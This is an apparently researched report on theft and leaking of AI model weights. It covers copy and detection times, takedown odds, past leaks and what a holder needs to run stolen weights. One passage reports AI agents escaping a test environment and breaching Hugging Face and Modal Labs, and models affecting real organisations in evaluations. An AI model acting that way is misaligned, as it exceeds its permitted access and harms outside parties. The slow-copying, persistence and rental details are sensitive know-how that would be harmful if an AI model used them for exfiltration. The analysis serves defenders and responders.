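In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the outsiders had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

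Nothing in the report suggests that the group held the weights, although press coverage called this a leak. The group only had access through a supplier's systems, and Anthropic could close that access. A developer in the same position can cut off the suspected accounts and check whether the outsiders can still produce new output from the model. If they can, they have either another way in or a copy of the weights.

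David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies had probably had access to Mythos, making such an incident nearly inevitable. Far fewer people can normally access a model's weights, so his reasoning doesn't apply directly to weight theft.

The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 come closer to a theft of weights. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig reports that the company discovered one breach on 6 October and suffered another on 24 October, when intruders reached its development machines through a compromised cloud provider.

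Reports differ on what the intruders got. Inc. Russia says that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised information in its notice of 9 November. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the first breach in some cases reached partially created AI models. Greig's account mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights. "Compromised" may mean only that the intruders could have read a file, not that they copied it. Since Fireworks hosts open models, any weights they took were probably versions that customers had adapted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted no confirmed thefts, but its count stopped at December 2025, so it does not cover this case.

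After a breach, customers can wait two weeks for an accurate account of what was stolen. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes such a wait at Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes workplace software. Fireworks told its partners about the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, and the developers at first believed that it affected only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved. The list of compromised data was final on 8 November, 15 days after the second intrusion. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that customers received a further notice the next day.

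### How long the copying takes

By the transfer formula given earlier, a set of files the size that burner22 claims would take these times to leave a developer's network:

| Average speed | Time to copy 7.72 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.7 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 17 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 7.1 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 77 days |

The last row illustrates a thief who copies slowly so that the traffic doesn't stand out. Brown and colleagues reported in January 2026 that compression could shorten the transfer. An insider who can reach the machines may not need the network, since 7.72 terabytes fits on one large hard drive. These times don't include getting in and finding the files, which may take far longer than the copying.

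Transfer time also helps to date a theft. The copying cannot have started before the developer saved the checkpoint, and if the thief posts the files, it must have finished before the posting. Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint on the 1st of a month and someone posted all 7.72 terabytes of it on the 10th. The thief must have started by the 9th at 1 gigabit per second, or by the 2nd or 3rd at 100 megabits per second. Uploading the files to a public site also takes time, which would make these dates earlier. The developer can then search a few days of network records instead of a year's. If the thief keeps the files secret, there is no posting date, and the search may have to cover the whole period since the checkpoint was saved.

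### How long a theft goes unnoticed

There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from which to measure the delay. The cases below involve other kinds of data or intruders, and their delays range from hours to more than a year and a half.

The longest delay between theft and discovery involved an insider. According to the US indictment, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include model weights. Google searched the history of his network activity only after learning that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, 19 months after they began. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade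 secrets in January 2026.

Ding took documents, which are tiny compared with a frontier model. Several terabytes leaving the network should be easier to notice, so 19 months is probably too long to be typical for stolen weights. The case is more useful as a warning that a company can have proof of a theft and not know it, since Google already had the records but did not look at them until it got an outside clue.

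In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its records of cybersecurity tests. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its models had affected real organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The review took little more than a week, counting from OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's report.

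The OpenAI incident is the best-dated of the three because both sides investigated it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week and found that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI worked out that the agents were probably its own, and it announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

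OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact. Stanciuc (2026) later reported, in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (29 July), that an agent had also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI needed more than a week to connect the agents with the attack, even though it controlled the machines they ran on, and a company watching for an outside thief would have less information.

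Ordinary break-ins are usually detected sooner. In 2024, intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days, according to Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder itself and 26 days when an outsider told it. Criminals who demand a ransom bring the overall median down by announcing themselves, which a spy has no reason to do. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. In the second Fireworks breach, the company spotted suspicious activity on the day the intruders reached its machines, according to Inc. Russia.

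Victims tend to notice hijacked access to a hosted model because they are billed for it. Greig quotes Mandiant's finding that fraudulent charges can exceed $100,000 in a day. Even so, some victims' charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. A developer gets no such warning when a thief runs stolen weights on his own hardware, because the developer isn't billed for that use.

Wide internal access makes an insider who steals files harder to spot, because many other people open the same files for legitimate reasons. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that any OpenAI employee who could see the company's code could also see technical details of many of its projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though the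 charge doesn't concern weights. OpenAI says its recent actions show its security programme working, and one person familiar with the matter said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

| Case | What the intruder took or reached | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on AI chips and data centres | 19 months |
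| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Systems of outside organisations | About 3 months for the earliest incident |
| Mandiant's cases, 2024 | Many kinds of data | 11 days (median) |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | 9 days for OpenAI to recognise its own agents |
| Fireworks, second breach, 2026 | Customer data, possibly including model weights | Same day, then 15 days to list what was affected at Notion |

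Even the ordinary delays are long compared with the time needed to copy a model. In 11 days, an intruder with a steady 1 gigabit per second could copy 7.72 terabytes 15 times. At 100 megabits per second, one copy would take about seven days. A developer that discovers an intruder near its weights should assume that the copy is complete unless its network records show otherwise. It can hope to interrupt the transfer only if it notices within hours or the thief has chosen to copy slowly. For an outside criminal, a reasonable first guess is that the theft happened days or weeks before it was discovered. If the suspect is an employee or a foreign intelligence service, the search should go back at least a year and a half.

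## When copies can no longer be recalled

A developer that discovers a leak after the copying has finished may still be able to reach everyone who holds the files, if there are only a few of them. Within a day or two of someone posting the files publicly, that may no longer be possible.

### The chance of removing every copy

Suppose people hold n complete copies, stored independently of one another, and a takedown campaign removes each copy with probability p. The chance that the campaign removes all of them is p multiplied by itself n times:

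chance of removing every copy = pⁿ

If a removal campaign has a 90% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, its chance of removing them all is a little under half with seven copies and about 5% with 28.

The full LLaMA set is a convenient size for estimating n. People often give it as 219 gigabytes because they count in binary gigabytes of about 1.07 billion bytes each. In ordinary gigabytes it is 235. One copy takes about 5.2 hours over a line of 100 million bits per second (100 Mbit/s). If we round this to five hours and assume that every holder passes on one full copy in that time, the number of copies doubles every five hours:

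number of copies after t hours = 2^(t/5)

The table combines the two formulas. The last three columns give the chance of removing every copy.

| Time since posting | Copies | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 day | 28 | 5% | 75% | 97% |
| 2 days | about 780 | practically zero | 0.04% | 46% |
| 3 days | about 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

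Responders could treat the spread as irreversible once the chance of removing every copy falls to one half, though there is no sharp cutoff. The chance falls to one half after about 14 hours if p, the chance of removing any given copy, is 0.9, after 31 hours if p is 0.99 and after 47 hours if p is 0.999. Missing one copy in 100 instead of one in 10 therefore gives responders only about 17 more hours.

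The formula assumes the copies are independent, which is often false. If a thousand copies are on one website, the site's owner can remove them all at once. In that case n should count the separate hosts and private disks, which makes the developer's position better than the number of copies suggests.

The formula also gives every copy the same chance of removal, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose 27 of 28 copies are certain to disappear and the last is on a disk that nobody knows about. The average chance of removal is 96%, so the formula gives a 36% chance of complete success, when the real chance is zero. In a public leak, p is best read as the share of holders whom the developer can find and who will comply, and complete removal fails if even one person outside that share keeps the files.

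### Why real torrents run faster or slower

Torrent software splits files into pieces, so users can upload the pieces they have while they download the rest. If a thousand people all upload and download at 100 Mbit/s and trade pieces perfectly, they can all finish in a little over five hours. If people shared only complete copies and the number of copies doubled each round, it would take about 50 hours to produce that many.

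Torrents can also be much slower, because many home connections upload far more slowly than they download. If the first person to share the LLaMA set can upload at only 20 Mbit/s, uploading one complete copy takes 26 hours. Some people also stop sharing as soon as they have the files.

Some people need only part of a release. The smallest LLaMA model takes about 19 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s, so useful partial copies can spread long before complete ones.

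Copies eventually stop doubling because most people who want the files already have them. Meta sent its first takedown demands four days after LLaMA was posted, and the formula gives about 600,000 copies by then. That is surely too many, since Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded it. But even with only 2,000 copies and a 99% chance of removing each one, Meta's chance of removing them all would have been about two in a billion.

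Cost used to limit the spread of large files. Presser explained that storage companies normally charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so distributing a popular model would cost thousands of dollars. At an illustrative price of 9 cents a gigabyte, the host would pay about $21 for each download of the LLaMA set and about $695 for each download of 7.72 terabytes, the size claimed for Numbat. Presser avoided this cost by using a free service, and torrent users share it by uploading over their own internet connections.

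### How a file of several terabytes changes the estimate

A larger file gives the developer more time, but how much depends on who is downloading it. These are the results for 7.72 terabytes under the same doubling assumption:

| Line speed | Time for one copy | Time until 28 copies exist | Even chance of removing all, p = 0.9 | Even chance of removing all, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 7.1 days | 34 days | 19 days | 44 days |
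| 1 Gbit/s | 17 hours | 3.4 days | 1.9 days | 4.4 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.7 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |

Hobbyists on household lines would need more than a month to make 28 copies, and many don't have 8 terabytes of free disk space. Universities, cloud customers and companies often have much faster connections, so a few of them could make the spread irreversible in an afternoon. They are easier to identify than anonymous hobbyists, and a university or a listed company has reasons to comply with a legal demand. But a legal demand gives the developer no leverage over an organisation in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

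The extra time also depends on nobody publishing a smaller version. A 16-bit model quantized to 4 bits would take about a quarter as long to copy. Numbat's files are supposedly at 4 bits already, which leaves much less room to shrink them without damaging the model.

### NovelAI, miqu and Llama 3.1

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and pictures, launched an image generator in early October 2022. On 6 October intruders broke into the company's code repositories, and a torrent of its software and models soon appeared on 4chan. NovelAI publicly acknowledged the break-in about a day later. By then it had little chance of containing the leak, because the main model was only about 4 gigabytes and could be downloaded in five or six minutes at 100 Mbit/s.

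The leaked model then survived inside other models. NovelAI had built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model with many other descendants. Hobbyists could therefore combine it with any of these by averaging the weights, a practice called merging:

merged weight = a × weight from model A + (1 − a) × weight from model B

Anything V3, a popular model for anime pictures that appeared about a month after the NovelAI leak, is widely thought to contain the leaked weights, and people merged it into many more models. If each merge gives equal shares to its two parents, the leaked model's share falls to one-sixteenth after four merges.

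A host can normally recognise a forbidden file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Merging a model with another changes nearly every number in the file, so the hash no longer matches. NovelAI would have had to compare the weights statistically and then argue about how small a share still counted as its property. Many people who used the merged models probably did not know where the weights came from.

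The NovelAI case is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted no confirmed thefts of weights. Intruders broke into the company, and its models got out. The report may have left the case out because the company's announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights, or because the count was meant to cover much larger models. Either way, the count shouldn't be taken to mean that nobody has ever broken into an AI company and come away with a working model.

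Mistral, a French AI company, did not demand the removal of its leaked model. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. About three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. On the model's Hugging Face page, he suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

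The largest of the uploaded versions was just under 50 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour to download at 100 Mbit/s. People built on the model even though it was quantized. Within days someone had converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which is easier to fine-tune, although the conversion couldn't restore the lost precision. Others soon used the result in model merges. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify which customer's copy had leaked, but it gave the company no way to recall the copies.

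Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, leaked as a torrent on 22 July, one day before its planned release. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, which take 18 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s. Someone with that connection who started downloading as soon as the torrent appeared would have gained a few hours at most. Meta released the weights on 23 July, so it had little reason to chase the leaked copies. The official release made the spread irreversible within a day of the leak, and the leak added almost nothing.

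### A takedown in under a day

The Claude Code leak began on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source code files on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Nolan reported that the leak did not expose any Claude model's weights. The case is still a useful test of takedowns because Anthropic acted on the first day and the main host cooperated.

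The debugging file was only 59.8 megabytes, which takes about five seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s. According to O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, copies of the code had spread across GitHub before sunrise. Users made forks, which *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes as personal copies of a repository. GitHub stores the forks, so the copying didn't depend on the users' internet connections.

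Anthropic's DMCA notice reached GitHub late the same day. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks. But GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories because the notice alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that a takedown of a repository would not automatically extend to its forks unless the notice explicitly included them. An owner can include them with a general statement if the network has more than 100 repositories. GitHub (2025) recorded an earlier use of this procedure, when a notice from Anthropic disabled 438 repositories in March 2025. Meta's 2023 notice had worked the same way. One notice can therefore remove thousands of copies on a site like GitHub, so the assumption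 of independence is wrong there, which helps the owner.

But the takedown's speed and reach made it less accurate. Many of the disabled repositories were forks of Claude Code's official public repository and contained no leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) mentions a developer known as Theo, whose fork contained only his own proposed edit. Anthropic soon withdrew most of the takedown, leaving only the original repository and 96 forks disabled, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. These were about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Some of the restored repositories may have contained leaked code, but Anthropic evidently couldn't separate them from the rest quickly.

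The takedown didn't recover the code. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, claims that users had forked the code more than 41,500 times before Anthropic withdrew the update, and that others had archived it on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices. The fork count is hard to reconcile with the 8,100 repositories GitHub reported taking down, and may include repositories without the leaked code. If the count is right, even the overbroad takedown reached at most a fifth of the copies. The decentralised archives matter more, since people can keep redistributing the code from a single surviving copy.

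A rewritten version was even harder to remove. Sigrid Jin, a developer from South Korea, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to recreate the core of Claude Code in another programming language. Within a day, 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the result, called Claw-Code. Its makers said it contained none of Anthropic's files, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reported weeks later that it was still available. Nobody can rewrite model weights this way, but distilling a leaked model has a similar effect because the new files contain none of the original numbers.

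Copyright was also an uncertain basis for the notices. According to heise online, Claude had reportedly written about 90% of the code, and American courts don't protect works that an AI creates without human authorship. Takedown notices for model weights raise a related doubt, because a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. Hosts usually comply before any court has considered the question, but someone determined to keep the files could contest the notice.

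A team that counts every page advertising a leak will overestimate the number of real copies and may spend its first days chasing fakes. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a scan that found 104 GitHub repositories created under related keywords within seven days of a code leak. The company confirmed that two of them distributed malware disguised as the leaked code. When GitHub removed such pages, the criminals opened new accounts.

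A frontier model would spread more slowly than the Claude Code source did. Source code is tiny, and any programmer can read or rewrite it on a laptop. A 7.72-terabyte model is about 129,000 times the size of the debugging file. But the Claude Code case does show that the owner's speed wasn't the problem, since Anthropic did in less than a day what took Meta 18 days in 2023.

| Leak | Size | One copy at 100 Mbit/s | Owner's first public step |
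|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | About 4 GB for the main model | 5 minutes | Acknowledged the break-in after about a day |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | 235 GB | 5.2 hours | Sent takedown demands after 4 days |
| miqu, January 2024 | Just under 50 GB | A little over an hour | Confirmed the leak after about 3 days and asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 810 GB | 18 hours | Released the weights after a day, as planned |
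| Claude Code, March 2026 (source code) | 59.8 MB | 5 seconds | Sent a takedown notice within a day |

### How people keep copies alive

A torrent lasts only as long as someone with a full set of pieces, called a seeder, keeps sharing them online. Many torrents die because their seeders lose interest. This mattered little for LLaMA because several torrents offered the model within days, CyberScoop reported. Less popular files can become unavailable when seeders leave, even if a takedown can't remove them, at least until someone with a copy on disk starts sharing again.

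Since then, hobbyists have built services to prevent such losses for open-weight models that might disappear from Hugging Face. The same methods would also work for leaked models. llama.garden, a torrent index, lets anyone publish a listing for a model or report that a torrent has no seeders. The reports go out over Nostr, a network of independent message servers, so closing the website would not delete them. To discourage false reports, the site requires the user's computer to run a calculation for about 10 seconds before it sends a report.

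The index may depend on Hugging Face more than it appears to. *llama garden introduces BitTorrent and web seeds for decentralized LLM distribution*, an unsigned summary that deserves some caution, describes torrents that fetch files from Hugging Face first and rely on other users later. If this is accurate, a takedown at Hugging Face soon after a listing appears could stop a new torrent before any user has a complete copy, but it would have no effect once a few users had finished downloading.

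Another project, darsay, runs anonymous boards where people list the models they want to preserve and who has a copy. They then pass the files on by hand, on physical disks. The site doesn't host any weights, so it would have nothing to remove if it received a takedown demand, and handing over a disk leaves no network traffic to trace.

LibreAGI is more organised. It is a members-only tracker, a service that helps torrent users find one another. People join by application or invitation and earn credit for seeding models, in proportion to the model's size and the time spent seeding. A member who seeds the only live copy of a model earns four times the usual rate. On 30 November 2026, the public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes (Park, *LibreAGI*, 2026). All but three came from the Qwen family of open-weight models, and 23 were versions that people had modified so that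 they no longer refuse requests.

LibreAGI's rules exclude leaked weights. Every upload must exactly match a public Hugging Face repository, and the original must carry one of three approved open licences. But the site's design would work equally well for leaked files if someone copied it without those rules. Its catalogue includes the data that torrent software uses to compute each torrent's identity, which doesn't depend on the tracker's address. If the site closed, members could move to another tracker and keep sharing the same files.

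There is little evidence yet of how well LibreAGI works. The Internet Archive first recorded the site on 1 November 2026, and Park could not see the members' area or check how many people were seeding. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so no entry had yet depended on the tracker to survive. The whole catalogue would fit on a 1-terabyte disk, and its largest entry is 84.5 gigabytes. Volunteers who can preserve models of that size might struggle with one of 7.72 terabytes, more than eight times the size of the entire catalogue.

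### Whether takedowns still reduce casual use

Takedown notices may be worth sending even when they can't remove every copy, because most people look for models on well-known sites, and many will give up if they have to find a torrent and judge whether it is safe. Bengio and colleagues hold this view.

The doubling formula supports them to some extent. If a campaign removes a share p of the copies and the rest keep spreading at the same rate, the number of copies returns to its previous level after this delay:

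delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − p))

A takedown that removes 90% of the copies delays the spread of the LLaMA set by about 17 hours, and that of a 7.72-terabyte file on home internet connections by almost 24 days. Takedowns are therefore far more useful against large models, provided they happen while the files are still spreading. Once everyone who wants a copy has one, removing public links delays only people who decide they want one later.

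The leaks offer less support for the idea that takedowns deter casual users. Casual users of LLaMA could find a converted copy on Hugging Face again within about four weeks of Meta's first takedown demands to the site. NovelAI's weights came back under other names in merged models, which were often easier to get than the original torrent. Users of Claude Code had a substitute within a day. None of the owners published download counts from before and after a takedown, so we can't tell how many people gave up. Takedowns most likely reduce casual use for days or weeks, and for less time if a good substitute is free.

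Takedowns might do more against a frontier model because few people could run one at home, but no leak so far has tested this. Casual users would need someone else to run the model for them on a cluster of expensive machines, probably rented from a cloud company. The developer could ask that company to shut the service down. If it agreed, all of the service's users would lose access at once, though existing copies of the weights would remain.

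Responders should worry less about casual users than about people planning serious harm, who will put up with a slow download or an unfamiliar website. A team deciding how much effort to spend on takedowns should therefore expect them to reduce the number of misusers without stopping the most determined ones.

### When one thief has the only copy

If a thief keeps the weights secret, there may be only one copy. With n equal to 1, the formula gives p as the chance of removing every copy. That chance is close to zero if the thief is a foreign government, and is likely to be high only if the police can reach the thief.

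The time to recover stolen weights before they are copied can still be short. An insider who carries 7.72 terabytes of weights out of the building on a hard drive could copy them to a second drive overnight. At a typical speed of 250 megabytes a second, this would take 8.6 hours.

Even a successful raid leaves doubt, because investigators can prove that a disk is empty but not that no other disk exists. Suppose they think it equally likely that the thief did or did not make a second copy, and that their search would find a second copy four times out of five. If they find only one, the chance that another is still hidden is one in six:

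0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/6

The figures are invented, but any realistic figures would leave some chance that a hidden copy exists. Disk purchase records, access logs and a confession can lower that chance but can't eliminate it.

A thief's promise to delete stolen files is unreliable. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that stole data for ransom, and found data from victims who had already paid. PowerSchool, an American maker of school software, paid intruders after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the files. In May 2025, someone used data from the same breach to extort school districts.

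Stolen weights would be at least as tempting to keep, since they remain useful as long as the model can do things that freely available models can't. A developer that recovers a disk or receives a promise of deletion should still plan as though a copy survives.

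## How long before the holder can run the model

Leaked weights are unusable until someone loads them into enough memory and runs them with the right software. LLaMA's first unapproved users needed at most two days to do this. Newer models could take longer to get running, because the largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than 40 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA model, and a closed model may also have an unpublished design.

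### What a holder needs besides the weights

A holder needs machines, a description of the network, inference software, a tokenizer (the file that turns text into numbered tokens and back) and people who can make these work together. The holder can pursue all of these at once, so the one that takes longest to get determines the time to first use.

| Need | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Hours, on machines the holder owns or can rent at once | Weeks or months, if suppliers have sold out |
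| Description of the network | Minutes, from a settings file beside the weights | Days or weeks of trial and error |
| Inference software | Minutes, if free programs support the design | Up to about three months for a new design |
| Tokenizer and prompt format | Minutes, from files beside the weights | Days or weeks |
| Skilled people | No delay, for a company or state with its own engineers | Weeks, to recruit them |

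The hard cases are estimates, which the evidence below supports only in part.

Weight files usually reveal most of a network's layout. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly on 27 July 2026. The model's official page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Most of the parameters are in "experts", separate blocks within a layer, and the model uses only 16 of a layer's 896 experts for each token. Someone with only the weights could count the experts from the dimensions of the files. The files wouldn't show how many experts the model uses per token, or which mathematical function it applies inside each expert. But they could try the likely options and check how well the model predicts ordinary text, since a wrong guess usually makes the predictions much worse.

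A missing tokenizer would be more of a nuisance. The model would output only numbers, and decoding them would be like solving a substitution cipher, with 160,000 symbols in K3's case. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from vLLM, a widely used free inference program, explains that K3's prompt format also requires exact control tokens around each message, which a special program inserts. A thief who gets the format wrong may conclude that a good model is a poor one, much as poor settings misled LLaMA's first users.

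### How much memory the weights take up

The number of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that the weights fill is another short sum:

accelerators = size of the weights / memory per accelerator, rounded up

The standard data-centre chip in 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300, one of the newest chips that hosts use to run K3, has 288 gigabytes.

| Model | Size of the weights | 80 GB accelerators | 288 GB accelerators |
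|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B at 16 bits | 130 GB | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA-65B at 4 bits | 32.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 at exactly 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1,560 GB | 20 | 6 |
| Hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 5,000 GB | 63 | 18 |
| The same model at 16 bits | 20,000 GB | 250 | 70 |

K3's files are larger than the simple sum because Moonshot stores only the experts at 4 bits and keeps the rest at 16, and because the 4-bit format also needs scaling factors.

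These counts are minimums because they leave out working memory. The hosting company umans.ai reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it ran K3 on two joined servers, each with eight B200s, the chip before the B300. One such server has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, just too little for K3's weights alone. The two together had nearly twice the memory the weights need, but the company's first arrangement could handle only two long automated tasks at a time and stopped making progress with four or more. A different arrangement on the same machines had room for about 150 long sessions. A thief with just enough hardware may therefore get very little out of it at first.

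Quantization lets a model run on less hardware but makes it less accurate. *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers a 594-gigabyte version of the model, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. This version's first choice for the next token matches the full model's 79% of the time, compared with 90% for an 861-gigabyte version. Unsloth calls the smallest version "surprisingly usable", but it is judging its own product, and small errors can add up over a long task. The quality also depends on the skill of whoever compresses the model. By Unsloth's measurements, another group's version of about 619 gigabytes predicted text 21 times worse than Unsloth's smaller one, on the usual measure.

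With these versions, K3 fits on a single older server. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* runs on eight H200s. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, qtum reports running a smaller version on eight H100s with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* reports 36 tokens a second on four B200s.

A hobbyist's own computer is a different matter. The machine has to read all the weights it uses for a token from memory before it can produce that token, which limits its speed:

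tokens per second ≤ memory speed in bytes per second / bytes read per token

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. At 1.7 bits each, they take up 22 gigabytes, so a desktop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most four or five tokens a second. But few desktops have enough memory to hold the whole compressed model, which is 594 gigabytes, and reading the weights from a fast disk would take about three seconds per token. In July 2025, Unsloth's *Kimi K2* offered a 245-gigabyte version of the previous model, which has 1 trillion parameters. That version ran at about five tokens a second on one gaming card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, hardware a determined hobbyist could own. A 10-trillion-parameter model compressed as far as K3 would need more than 2 terabytes.

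### Renting the machines

Most people outside large companies would have to rent GPUs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. At that price, a server with eight B300s costs about $44 an hour, $1,050 a day or $31,400 for 30 days. Three such servers, enough to run the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, cost about $94,000 for 30 days. The real price of a B300 is probably higher, because the group includes a gaming card.

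Older chips are cheaper to rent, but their rents have also risen. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that an H100 rented for $2.80 an hour in March 2026, down from $6.62 in late 2023. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites later figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the increase since January at 35% for H100 rents and 160% for H200 rents.

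The bigger obstacle in 2026 was finding machines. SemiAnalysis lists H100s for immediate hire as sold out from February to April, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. China had the same problem. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September someone offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental, well above the going rate, and found no supply. A newcomer with stolen weights and plenty of money might therefore wait weeks for machines, while a company or state that already has some would not have to wait.

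### Kimi K3 and other open releases

When a developer publishes a large model, other people have to get it running from the files, much as a thief would, so open releases are a useful test of how long that takes.

Outside users could run Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. vLLM supported the model at release, and so did SGLang, a rival free program, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). umans.ai, which had no agreement with Moonshot and no early access, used the public download and was offering K3 to customers before the day ended. Within a day its setup was passing tests of the model's ability to use software tools, and on 1 August, five days after release, it opened the service to everyone. Downloading the 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

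The first widely used compressed versions of Kimi K3 took two days to appear. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* dates Unsloth's to 29 July. Converting the files is now quick and cheap. An unsigned Hugging Face page, also titled *Kimi K3 GGUF*, describes a script that does it on 94 rented machines in about five minutes for about $4.

But umans.ai depended on software that others had finished in advance with Moonshot's help. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) explained that Moonshot had shared details of the architecture, contributed the first version of the code and let selected partners test it. Nvidia and AMD wrote parts of the software for their own chips. vLLM's developers had also persuaded Moonshot to announce the model before publishing the weights, to give them time to prepare. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes the hosting company's work with pre-release versions of both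 programs. vLLM also supported DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and MiniMax M3 in June 2026 on the day each was released. These cases show how quickly outsiders can start when the developer wants people to use the model and helps them, but a thief would not get that help.

Two older releases come closer to a thief's position. In March 2024 the company xAI published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, as a 318-gigabyte torrent. xAI had trained it with its own unusual software, as Willison noted that day, and released only basic code for running it. Volunteers added support for it to llama.cpp, Gerganov's program for running models on ordinary computers, in about a week. Qwen3-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, used a new kind of attention (the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones), and llama.cpp's volunteers needed about 11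 weeks to support it, even though Alibaba had published working code.

K3 uses a related kind of attention in most of its layers, yet Unsloth had it running in a modified llama.cpp within two days, most likely because earlier work on such designs had already solved much of the problem. If so, the time it takes to get a stolen model running depends more on how far its design departs from published designs than on its size.

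### A secret design or unusual chips

LMSYS's account of adding K3 to SGLang, a program for running models, gives some idea of how much work a new design takes. K3's attention layers keep a running summary that they overwrite at every token, while older designs store data for each token and never change it. SGLang's developers had to rebuild the parts of the program that relied on the older behaviour. Their first working version produced 44 tokens a second for a single user, and 15 rounds of improvement raised this to about 113. A thief could skip that tuning at first, since 44 tokens a second is already faster than people read.

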